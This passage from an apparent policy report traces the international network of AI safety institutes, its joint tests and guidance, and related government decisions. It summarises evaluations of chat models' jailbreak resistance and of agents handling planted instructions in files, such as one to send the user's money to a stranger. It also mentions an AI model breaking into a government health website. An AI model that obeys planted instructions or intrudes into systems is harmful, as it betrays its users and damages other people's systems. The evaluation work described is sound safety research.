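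The Fed may also have left because its governors anticipated the new president. It joined in December 2020, shortly after Biden's election (Banking Exchange, *The Federal Reserve to Pull Out of Climate Coalition*) but still in Trump's first term, with Powell as chair (ESG Today, *U.S. Federal Reserve Leaves Climate Risk-Focused Central Bank Coalition*). Powell was also chair when it left, three days before Trump's second inauguration, so both decisions came between an election and the inauguration that followed. Republicans had been pressing the Fed over climate policy for years (BNN Bloomberg, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Global Climate Coalition*, 2025). The board voted 5–0 to leave, with two governors abstaining. The timing does not prove this explanation, but it fits it better than it fits a slow change in the network's work.

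The Fed lost almost nothing by leaving the NGFS, which had no standard for it to breach and whose published scenarios it could presumably go on reading. The remaining members could only say that they regretted and respected the decision, as they did in Sustainable Investor's *US Federal Reserve Withdraws From NGFS*, where they called the network a “coalition of the willing”. The Fed would lose much more by leaving the Basel Committee, where decisions need consensus. It would give up its power to block a rule that foreign regulators might then apply to American banks abroad, and its means of pressing for tighter rules on European banks.

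Independence from ministers lets officials keep a commitment but does not give them a reason to. It allowed Yellen to refuse a Republican congressman in 2017, but in 2025 an equally independent board did what Republicans had wanted without anyone forcing it to.

The two networks differ in age, subject and American influence, so the comparison can't show which difference was decisive. Partisan feeling about climate change may be enough to explain the exit. Still, regular meetings did not keep the Fed or the FDIC in the NGFS, which is evidence against the idea that such contact alone keeps officials loyal to a group.

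A government that dislikes a Basel standard can delay it, soften it or apply it to fewer banks, and still keep its seat on the Basel Committee. This may be another difference from the NGFS, which required so little of its members that the Fed had no unpopular obligation to weaken. If the Fed wanted to satisfy the network's critics, leaving was the simplest concession it could offer.

### What lasted

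The United States has stayed in the Basel Committee through every change of president since 1975, including both victories by Donald Trump, who distrusted international bodies. Ties with foreign regulators probably helped, but the officials who defended membership in 2017 pointed to what the United States gained from it.

The Basel minimum has lasted too, with more exceptions. When Trump's Treasury wanted lighter rules in 2017, it mostly used Basel as the benchmark for judging which US rules were excessive, and his regulators did the same in 2026. Deregulators could have proposed dropping the capital ratios altogether, but they treated the Basel minimum as a reasonable place to stop, except where the leverage ratio conflicted with their aims. It is hard to tell whether they stopped there out of respect for the agreement or because banks that fell below the minimum might face trouble in foreign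 markets.

Politicians and banks also kept arguing in the Committee's terms, such as risk-weighted assets, surcharges and output floors. These shared terms make departures from the standards easier to see, but both sides of a domestic dispute can use them. Opponents of the 2023 proposal, for example, cited the international text against the American regulator, complaining that the proposal was stricter than Basel.

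Peer ties did not hold the members to the agreed dates or the full text. Delay is the easiest departure to defend because a member that postpones a rule still officially intends to adopt it. The Committee can publish how late each member is, but it cannot tell a slow member from one that has given up until the member announces a decision. By early December 2026, none of the three largest Western members had announced that it would abandon the 2017 package.

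## What has the network done since the United States changed course?

Before the United States changed course, its institute chaired the San Francisco launch and helped lead the first joint test. Since then, the network's members have met at least four times, published two more joint tests and written a guidance document. Their accounts of the meetings list the ten members but seldom record who attended, so for some meetings an outsider cannot tell whether any Americans were there.

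| Date and place | Result | American part on record |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Paris | Second joint test, in ten languages | At most, comments on the cyber analysis |
| July 2025, Vancouver | Third joint test, on AI agents | None in the test |
| December 2025, San Diego | New name, British coordinator, first points of consensus | CAISI hosted the meeting |
| February 2026, India | Planned meeting at the AI Impact Summit | CAISI expected the discussions to continue there |
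| July 2026, Seoul | Best practice document | CAISI's draft guideline is its main source |

### A test in ten languages

South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, lists the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan as leaders of the network's joint testing in November 2024. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the second test, which they presented in International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a paper for a meeting in Paris on 11–12 February 2025, the week of the AI summit there. They wanted to know whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages.

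*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. The institutes took 699 English prompts from three public collections, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Native speakers checked the translations into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore's team then put the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people from the participating institutes reviewed the answers in their own languages. When the two disagreed, the human verdict counted.

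Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, but for both models the results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result. The models were best at resisting requests to violate intellectual property and worst at resisting jailbreaks. In several languages, including Malay, Cantonese and Kiswahili, they sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The judge model disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which records what each member did in all three joint tests. Vij and colleagues treated their results as indicative only, because they had run the tests only once in most languages and had few reviewers.

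There is little evidence that the United States took part. Vij and colleagues list representatives of the other nine members and none from the American institute. Adan and colleagues credit the Americans with some input on the analysis of a separate British-led cybersecurity strand, but they rate the evidence for this as low, a rating they use when a report does not name the institute. The Australian government's summary, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), also omits the United States. Trump had been in office for only three weeks when the results came out, and some of the work may have been done before his inauguration, so the apparent absence of the United States is weak evidence about his policy.

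### A test of AI agents

The third test is stronger evidence. Korea AISI planned it for April to July 2025, entirely under the new administration. The members published the results for their meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine members contributed, and Adan and colleagues state that the tenth, the United States, did not. The participants' published accounts give no reason. Lutnick replaced the American institute's tasks in June, so its staff may have had no clear authority to join, or they may have been busy.

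The subject was AI agents, which are models that plan a course of action and use tools such as email or a web browser to carry it out. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe three kinds of task:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
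- The user asks for something harmless, but a file that the agent opens contains a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction.
- The user's request is harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent should ask for clarification or leave the password out.

The network's members selected 158 tasks, including ten that Kenya wrote on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and tested two agents in nine languages. The tools only simulated their effects, so nobody could lose real money. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task.

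Agents did much worse than chat models had in February. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts their pass rate in English at about 40%. The best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, while the highest pass rates in the February test were about 99%. The institutes warned that the two tests used different models and topics. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of the agents' records, and were more lenient in most languages. Adan and colleagues report that the judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

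Britain led the other strand, on cybersecurity. The British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models tasks from Cybench and Intercode, two public sets of hacking problems. The teams all started with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, then each varied some of the settings. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results and left the other's largely unchanged. The models had run into bugs in the test environment in 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

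UK AISI called this the largest exercise the members had run. The members managed without the Americans because they used public benchmarks and mostly open models, and because Britain and Singapore supplied the software and much of the labour. They had now run three joint tests in eight months. As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later published test.

### The new name and the coordinator

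CAISI hosted the members' next meeting in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The network came out of the meeting with a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) announced both changes on 9 December.

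British officials said the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, stressed trust, which the government expected to lead to wider adoption of AI and new jobs. Nobody explained why the network dropped the word "safety". The announcement uses it only in the old name and never uses the word "risk".

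By then, two of the founding institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names. The British one had replaced it with "security" in February 2025 to signal its focus on national security, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*. The network's old name therefore no longer described the institutes that had led its first test, apart from Singapore's. That was reason enough to change it. It is also reasonable to suspect that the members chose a name the Trump administration could accept, although no public document records an American request.

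The coordinator's role is modest. The announcement describes Britain as "helping shape efforts" to measure AI rigorously, and does not mention the chair that the United States held at the launch. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* refers to the role "in 2026", which suggests a one-year term. But a named coordinator at least gives the other members someone to ask when work stalls, which the San Francisco texts did not.

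CAISI gave its own account two months later, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It tied its participation to Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, and to promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. It also promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The statement is the best evidence that the United States had remained an active member, but nothing in it suggests that the Americans felt bound by what they had agreed with the other members in 2024.

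### Points of consensus, February 2026

In February the members published eight points they had agreed on after San Diego. They said evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and publish enough about the method for others to repeat it. Reports should describe each evaluation separately, and non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. Evaluators should also check their results for errors, estimate uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures.

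Transparency and reproducibility were among the six qualities in the 2024 joint statement on risk assessment. The new list leaves out three of the others: the link to measures that reduce risk, the consultation of outsiders and the repeated assessments. Whether evaluators should use "risk models" at all had become an open question. A risk model is an account of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm, for instance how a model's knowledge of chemistry could help someone make a weapon. Some attendees noted that not every evaluation measures risk, and a school mathematics test, for example, does not. But the members' subject had changed from risk assessment in 2024 to evaluation in general by 2026.

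They also left open how much evaluators should disclose when details of a test could help someone misuse a model. Canada's institute addressed this in *What information should AI evaluators share?* UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that post as arguing for maximum transparency, except for details such as chemical weapons data or successful jailbreaks. Singapore wrote about testing whole applications instead of models alone, and France wrote about what to test first when money is short. The series also included a post from the EU AI Office, according to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, but none from CAISI.

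### The best practice document

The members finished their first joint guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, held alongside ICML, another AI research conference. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) (NAAIMES is the network's new initials) is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI models for businesses and governments. It covers only automated evaluations, where software or another AI model scores the answers, because the members expected newcomers to start with those. It assumes that evaluators will use existing tests.

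On *objectives*, the members advise evaluators to write down why they are testing, define exactly what ability they want to measure, and then check that the questions measure it. A test that nearly every strong model passes cannot rank strong models, and a model that saw the questions during training may score well without having the ability.

On *comparability*, the members say that scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out the most that each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. In the 2024 pilot, this advice would have ruled out the software differences that caused the gap in mathematics scores. It would have allowed the Americans' tuned prompt on the reading test if they had explained their purpose and recorded what they did.

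Institutes also have to allow the same number of tries for their results to be comparable. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and each try is independent. If an evaluator counts the problem as solved when any of five tries succeeds, the model's chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Two institutes could correctly report 30% and 83% for the same model.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the ability being measured, for example by improving the prompt or letting the model reason for longer. If evaluators improve the prompt on the same questions they use for the final score, they may only be fitting it to those questions. The members therefore recommend three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score, kept unseen until tuning is finished.

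The split makes small tests less precise. Of 200 questions, an evaluator might use four for experiments, 147 for tuning and 49 for the final score. If the model gets about 80% of the 49 right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 49), or 5.7 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way. That margin is wider than the nine-point gap between the American and British scores on the pilot's reading test. The members say the percentages are only a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of questions matters more, and they advise evaluators to calculate in advance how many they need.

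Evaluators should keep records of every input and output, including those of the judge model, along with the model version, the company that hosted it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. They should label trial runs to distinguish them from final ones. They should also read transcripts for signs of trouble, such as signs that the model found the answers online, that it behaved differently because it noticed it was being tested, or that the hosting company ran a cheaper, weaker version of it. Such records would have made it quicker to find the causes of the differences between the pilot's scores.

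The advice is sound, but the members addressed it to outside evaluators and did not commit to following it themselves, so a member that ignored it would not be breaking a promise to the others. The advice also has no section on sharing results among governments.

### The American source

The members say their document builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's guideline for automated tests of language models. They took their three principles for designing a test from it (comparability, realistic conditions and control of costs), and most of the later sections refer readers to it for more detail. The text they relied on was a draft, which CAISI had opened for comment until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The links in the July document still lead to that first public draft.

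CAISI's instructions include helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards, and here its draft shaped a common text among ten members. This resembles the export of rules by strong agencies that Raustiala described. But Britain and Singapore also influenced the text. The three-way split of questions comes from a British protocol, and the members use the British term "elicitation" where CAISI writes "performance optimisation". They also recommend Britain's and Singapore's testing software and cite a Singaporean starter kit. For log analysis, they cite a paper that UK AISI and CAISI wrote together.

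### What stayed, shrank or vanished

| San Francisco plan, 2024 | Announcement, December 2025 | Best practice document, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance AI safety and help people understand risks | Neither appears | Misuse in cyberattacks is one example of a reason to test |
| Research on the risks and capabilities of AI | The science of measurement and evaluation | Open questions about method |
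| Common testing practices, perhaps with joint exercises | Common practices are the main purpose | Detailed advice on one kind of test |
| Shared guidance, for example on interpreting tests | Helping countries align on best practices | How to run a test, without how to interpret it |
| Engage countries in all regions and share tools with them | No such plan | Public advice that evaluators anywhere can use |

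The biggest loss is in what the document covers. The members left out red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards), tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. These tests bear most directly on whether a model is dangerous. NAAIMES refers readers to other guidance on some of them and may return to them later. Starting with the easiest kind of test is sensible for a first document, and the advice on records and uncertainty would also be useful for the harder kinds.

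Synthetic content, the subject of the $11 million announced in San Francisco, does not appear in the December announcement either.

### Adaptation or loss of purpose?

A defender of the network would argue that the members kept the United States in the network by narrowing the work to measurement. CAISI's tasks still included testing and writing guidelines, so it had this work in common with the others. It had contributed little or nothing to the two joint tests of 2025, but it hosted the next meeting and supplied the main source for the next text. Measurement was also not new to the network, since the members had given the method priority over the results in all three joint tests.

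A critic would answer that the members gave up their purpose to get an American signature. They stopped mentioning safety, and fifteen months after the Vancouver test they had published no other test. They also got less in return than it seems. CAISI published its draft guideline for anyone to use, so the others could have built on it without having the United States as a member. American test results and staff time would have been more useful, but there is little record of either reaching the network. In the summer of 2026, a few months after the members had agreed that evaluations should be transparent, CAISI also stopped publishing most of its own assessments.

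The critic has a weaker case for blaming Washington for the end of joint testing. Nine members had run the largest test without the United States, and the network's new name did not prevent them from running another. They may have decided that their limited staff were better used writing down what they had learned, or Britain, as coordinator, may have preferred this. The narrower focus also suited Britain, whose own institute had moved from safety to security before the network changed its name.

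The network has kept meeting. Its members met about every five months from February to December 2025 and again in July 2026, with another meeting planned between those last two, and all ten were still listed in Seoul. Every documented meeting produced more than a communiqué, so the network is not yet what Gray calls a zombie.

The network has kept only part of its purpose. Its members have done more to develop common ways of testing than they did in 2024, but in their recent texts they no longer present the work as a way to make AI safer. On the evidence so far, they gave up a lot to keep a member that had taken little part in their tests. The trade will look better if CAISI starts to share results again.

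UK AISI says the members will next agree on further best practices, particularly for agents. Their last joint test was also about agents, and CAISI's draft already covers some of the same topics.

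## Did the other members keep their institutes and their commitments?

None of the nine other members has left the network, and none that had an institute in 2024 has closed it. UK AISI still listed all nine as members in July 2026. Australia and France, which had not yet announced an institute in the autumn of 2024, have each set one up since. It is harder to say whether the nine kept their commitments, because they committed to so little in the San Francisco texts.

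| Member | Body in 2024 | Body by late 2026 | Main output since 2025 | Change of leader since the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No institute | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Work on joint tests; agreements with AI developers | None; new industry minister in 2025 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Same name | Co-led the synthetic content agenda; paper on what evaluators should share | New prime minister in 2025, same party |
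| EU | AI Office, with regulatory duties | Same name and duties | Code of practice for developers of the largest models | New Commission in December 2024, same president |
| France | No institute | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Paper on what to test when resources are short | Several prime ministers, same president |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Same name; cyber evaluation added | Guide to attacking safeguards; benchmarks for Japanese use | New prime minister in 2025, same party |
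| Kenya | No institute | Still a listed member | Tasks on fraud and impersonation for the 2025 test of agents | None |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Same name | Ran much of the 2025 joint testing; paper on testing whole applications | None |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Same name | Joint tests; attacks on models that handle images and sound | New president from a rival party in 2025 |
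| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute, in the Cabinet Office | Public report on trends in frontier AI | New prime minister in 2026, same party |

The institutes differ greatly in size. A campaigners' release on EIN Presswire, *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), put the British budget at £66 million a year, with more than 100 technical staff. Australia committed A$29.9 million to start its institute, according to the personal blog hey.paris. That is about £15 million, less than a quarter of Britain's budget for one year.

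Their tasks also differ. Japan's institute opened in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026), an article in a Japanese online newspaper, lists its three tasks as studying standards for safety evaluation, studying how to carry out evaluations, and cooperating with foreign institutes such as the British and American ones. CAISI's mandate no longer includes such cooperation.

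### What Britain dropped in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration at the end of the Paris summit. The new name would reflect a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would gain a team on criminal misuse, shared with the interior ministry, and would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech".

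Ministers and critics described the change differently. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said that ministers had cut out harms they had earlier committed to tackling through the institute. Both accounts can be right if the institute's staff had done little on bias. The change would then have made little immediate difference to their work, but it would have ended any expectation that they would do more.

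Kyle (2025) explained the new remit ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that it matched what the public expected of such a body and that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He did not mention Washington. He had also told the institute to lead in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and he warned that some risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Britain therefore kept the concern about loss of human control, the part of the old safety agenda that fits least well with CAISI's list of "demonstrable risks".

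The narrower remit fits poorly with the joint statement on risk assessment, which British officials had helped to draft three months earlier and which covers a broad range of harms. Biased software that thousands of employers use to screen applicants would be one such harm. Britain broke no commitment, because each member had kept the flexibility to adapt its assessments. No other member is on record as objecting.

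Britain did better on transparency. In December 2025 its institute published the Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of tests. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by DSIT (then the science and technology ministry), models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried, but finding a general way to do so had taken minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one. DSIT promised to publish the report regularly, whereas CAISI largely stopped publishing such findings the following summer.

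### Australia's late institute

The Australian government announced its institute on 25 November 2025, ten months after Trump took office and almost six months after Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name of the American one. It went ahead even though the change in US policy had given it an excuse to abandon the plan.

Australian ministers cited the country's international commitments when they announced its institute. At a press conference, Tim Ayres, the industry minister, said the institute would work across the "global network of AI safety institutes that Australia signed up to" (*Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). His colleague Andrew Charlton said the government was now delivering on its Seoul summit commitment to establish an institute. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre in Sydney, took the announcement as confirming Australia's 2024 commitment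 to the network.

The Seoul text was weaker than Charlton suggested, and Australia could have kept sending people from its science agency. But its ministers treated a loose statement as a promise, and they kept it after the country that led the network had lost interest in the network's original purpose. Of all the episodes in the nine members' record, this one comes closest to showing that the network influenced a government.

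Australia set up an institute, but not clearly because of its international commitment. The Labor government that made the promise was still in office, so the promise did not have to survive a change of government. The government also took 18 months to act, although the Seoul text set no deadline. It was under pressure at home as well, where calls for an institute dated back to 2023, according to the campaigners' release. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed a letter asking for one in March 2025, the Business Council of Australia supported it, and in a University of Queensland survey 90% of respondents said they would trust AI more if the country had one. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the announcement by Ayres and Charlton, mentions the network only as a partner and gives the harms and benefits of AI for Australians as the reasons for the institute.

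Australia's AI Safety Institute lists three goals on its *About us* page: to test new models and applications, to help regulators respond to harms, and to shape AI development and governance in Australia's interests. It takes part in the network, works with the country's signals intelligence agency and has agreements with leading AI developers.

Events in 2026 gave the government stronger reasons of its own. In June, Australian researchers and companies lost access to the most advanced models when the United States restricted them to its own nationals, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia’s interests*. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had broken into a government health statistics website. On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate binding rules requiring frontier AI companies to maintain security controls, manage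 serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly.

A new regulator would enforce the rules, with technical advice from the institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, links the plan to the break-in and to a parliamentary committee's advice. Ministers have not yet published a draft law or defined which companies it would cover. If the law passes, Australia's institute will more closely resemble the EU AI Office, and CAISI's instruction to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology could apply to both.

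### New leaders in Britain, South Korea and Japan

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up Britain's institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election, four months before the network launched in San Francisco. The institute faced another test on 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister.

Burnham dissolved DSIT, the department that housed the institute, on his first day. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government from the centre. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when ministers reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Burnham also promoted Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had announced Britain's role as the network's coordinator, and let him attend cabinet, as The Straits Times reported in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British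 AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

Within months the government had strengthened the institute. In September it made Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a government AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In October it added £120 million to the institute's funding, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury justified the wider package by arguing that AI's economic benefits depend on protection against cyber and biological threats (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

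The American government was also moving its testers closer to the president that autumn, and critics feared political interference with their findings. The same could happen in Britain, though so far Burnham has used the institute's findings publicly. Around the start of December he asked it to publish a letter briefing him on growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He offered its expertise to other countries and said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Downing Street did not mention the network, although Britain was its coordinator that year.

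South Korea kept its institute through a sharper political change. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government opened the institute in November 2024. He declared martial law the following month and later lost office, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the election of June 2025. Korean staff were then in the middle of the network's third joint test, and they finished it. The institute's first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, was still in charge a year later, when the network met in Seoul.

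In Japan, Sanae Takaichi replaced Shigeru Ishiba in October 2025. Both belong to the Liberal Democratic Party, as did Fumio Kishida, who had announced the institute. On 14 July 2026 her cabinet approved a revised national AI plan that calls for a substantial expansion of the institute's capabilities, with help from foreign agencies and AI developers (The Nation Thailand, *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*). But in November she called for closer cooperation on AI safety at a meeting in France and then did not sign its final document (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*). Governments seem to find it easier to pay for an institute than to accept new international rules.

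Burnham, Lee and Takaichi are not known to have wanted to close their institutes, so their good record does not show whether the network would have stopped a leader who did.

### Agreements between pairs of institutes

Several members have also formed direct links outside the network. On 25 May 2026, Narayan and Charlton signed a memorandum in Canberra between the British and Australian institutes. The institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, work together on best practice and possibly exchange staff, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

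Canada and South Korea followed with a memorandum of understanding on 8 July. Their institutes will exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, consult regularly, and support common standards for evaluating frontier AI, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Kim said that his institute saw itself “not as a regulator but as a sherpa”, which fits its voluntary work with developers and foreign testers. The memorandum also covers synthetic content, but it is unclear from the announcement whether South Korea was paying the money it had promised in San Francisco for research on that subject.

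The first technical workshop between the Japanese and Korean institutes took place on 8 and 9 October 2026, with about 30 researchers and engineers. On the first day the Koreans presented their policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese presented trials in areas such as healthcare and robotics. On the second day the two teams compared ways of testing models across languages and cultures. The Korean team also described how it runs test attacks on models that handle images and sound as well as text. The Japanese guide has a gap here, because its worked example covers only text.

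Japan's main contribution on the second day was JAI-Trust, a project to build benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. Its eight working groups cover bias, misinformation, harm from conversations with AI, specialised fields, jailbreaking, data leaks, agents and security. So Japan was building tests for bias well after Britain had removed it from its institute's remit.

Two institutes that trust each other can agree on who sees a company's test results, which the full network never did. But the agreements between pairs are no firmer than the network's own texts. The British and Australian ministers only raised the possibility of staff exchanges, and the Japanese and Koreans signed nothing at their workshop and announced no next step.

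It is hard to tell whether the network produced these links. Some influence is likely, because the officials had worked together in its joint tests and the subjects overlap. But the list of international activities on the Japanese institute's website is evidence against this. According to 春夏冬, it has three entries about the network between November 2024 and July 2025. The next five are about other things, although the network was still meeting: two events connected with Japan's own Hiroshima process on AI, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Korean workshop.

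### Network, law or security?

*Domestic law* explains the survival of the EU AI Office better than that of the other institutes. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the office, the job of supervising developers of general-purpose models, and that duty does not depend on the network. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, more than a year after its institute opened, and it permits but does not require the science minister to run such an institute. Japan passed its AI law in May 2025, 15 months after its institute opened. Britain, Canada and Singapore have kept their institutes without a comparable law. A law may make an institute harder to close, but most members did not need one to start or keep theirs.

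Security concerns fit the timing of the money better than any other explanation. The draft of Japan's revised plan pointed to the risk of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Britain announced its extra £120 million two days after governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Australia's binding rules followed the break-in at its health website. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources had already warned in *Keep Australians safe*, part of the earlier national plan, that AI was likely to worsen existing security threats and create new ones.

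Ministers seldom mention the network when they state their reasons, but this is only weak evidence that it did not matter to them. A minister who wants money from the treasury will talk about hackers, since few voters have heard of a network of testers.

Security can also be a reason to cooperate. Most of the leading developers are American, so governments elsewhere need help to test their models. Japan plans for its institute to strengthen ties with developers and foreign agencies so that it can get access to the latest models, according to the South Korean newspaper Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*. If that access depends on the network, it counts in the earlier inequality as a benefit that Japan would lose by withdrawing, but it may come from Anthropic or the British institute instead. Narayan admitted in October that Britain's own access is not secure, after reports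 that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The Australian ministers' statements suggest that the network helped persuade governments to set up and keep their institutes. However, the British institute survived the 2024 election before the network was launched, and India, which is not a member, announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. Governments evidently set up and keep such institutes without belonging to the network.

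Self-interest gives a government a reason to test models, but less of a reason to share what it finds. A member that tests only for its own security will keep its most useful results to itself or trade them with a partner that has something to offer. If the network holds members to their commitments, they should sometimes share results they would rather keep. No member publishes a record of what it has shared, so outsiders can't check whether this happens. The public evidence is not encouraging, since members spent more on their own institutes in 2026 while the network published no new joint test. Japan's institute and CAISI published separate assessments of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

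Budget papers would also help show whether the network made a difference. If an institute kept its funding because its staff told the finance ministry that a cut would break a promise to foreign partners, the network would deserve some of the credit. Governments rarely release such papers while the officials concerned are still in post. Kenya could be another test, since it has no large AI developer whose models it needs to check and, unlike the EU, no law that requires testing. But its published contribution to the network's work is too small to show what membership alone can get a government to do.

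## What happened when Washington restricted British access to American models?

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first letting UK AISI test it. By the end of the month the press reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British until American officials had examined them. On 12 October the British AI minister said that British testers would get the latest models after all. The dispute divided two founding members of the network in a year when Britain was coordinating it.

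### Why UK AISI depends on American companies

UK AISI can test open models, which include most of those in the network's joint tests, without anyone's permission. The strongest models are closed, meaning their developers keep them on their own computers and decide who may use them. The Indian Express noted that Britain is home to no major AI developer. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it.

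The institute could wait until a closed model goes on sale and test it like any other customer, but then the model's safeguards would be on, and the institute would find any weakness too late for the developer to fix it before release. Some models never go on general sale. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, so no outside body could examine it without the company's consent.

No British law requires developers to hand over their models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) described UK AISI's work as “voluntary collaboration” with developers and said it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. Asked in July 2025 whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people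 use them. A bank supervisor can restrict a foreign bank if she distrusts its home country's rules, but UK AISI had no comparable power over Anthropic.

The government also kept quiet about which models the institute received. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that ministers gave no “running commentary on models being tested”. Outsiders therefore had little chance of noticing when the institute had not received a model.

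### The partnership of April 2024

The American and British institutes signed a partnership agreement in April 2024 that let them start testing models together immediately, according to MeriTalk. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that year and shared the results with the American institute, SC Magazine reported. When the American institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST announced that it would work closely with the British institute in suggesting safety improvements to the two companies.

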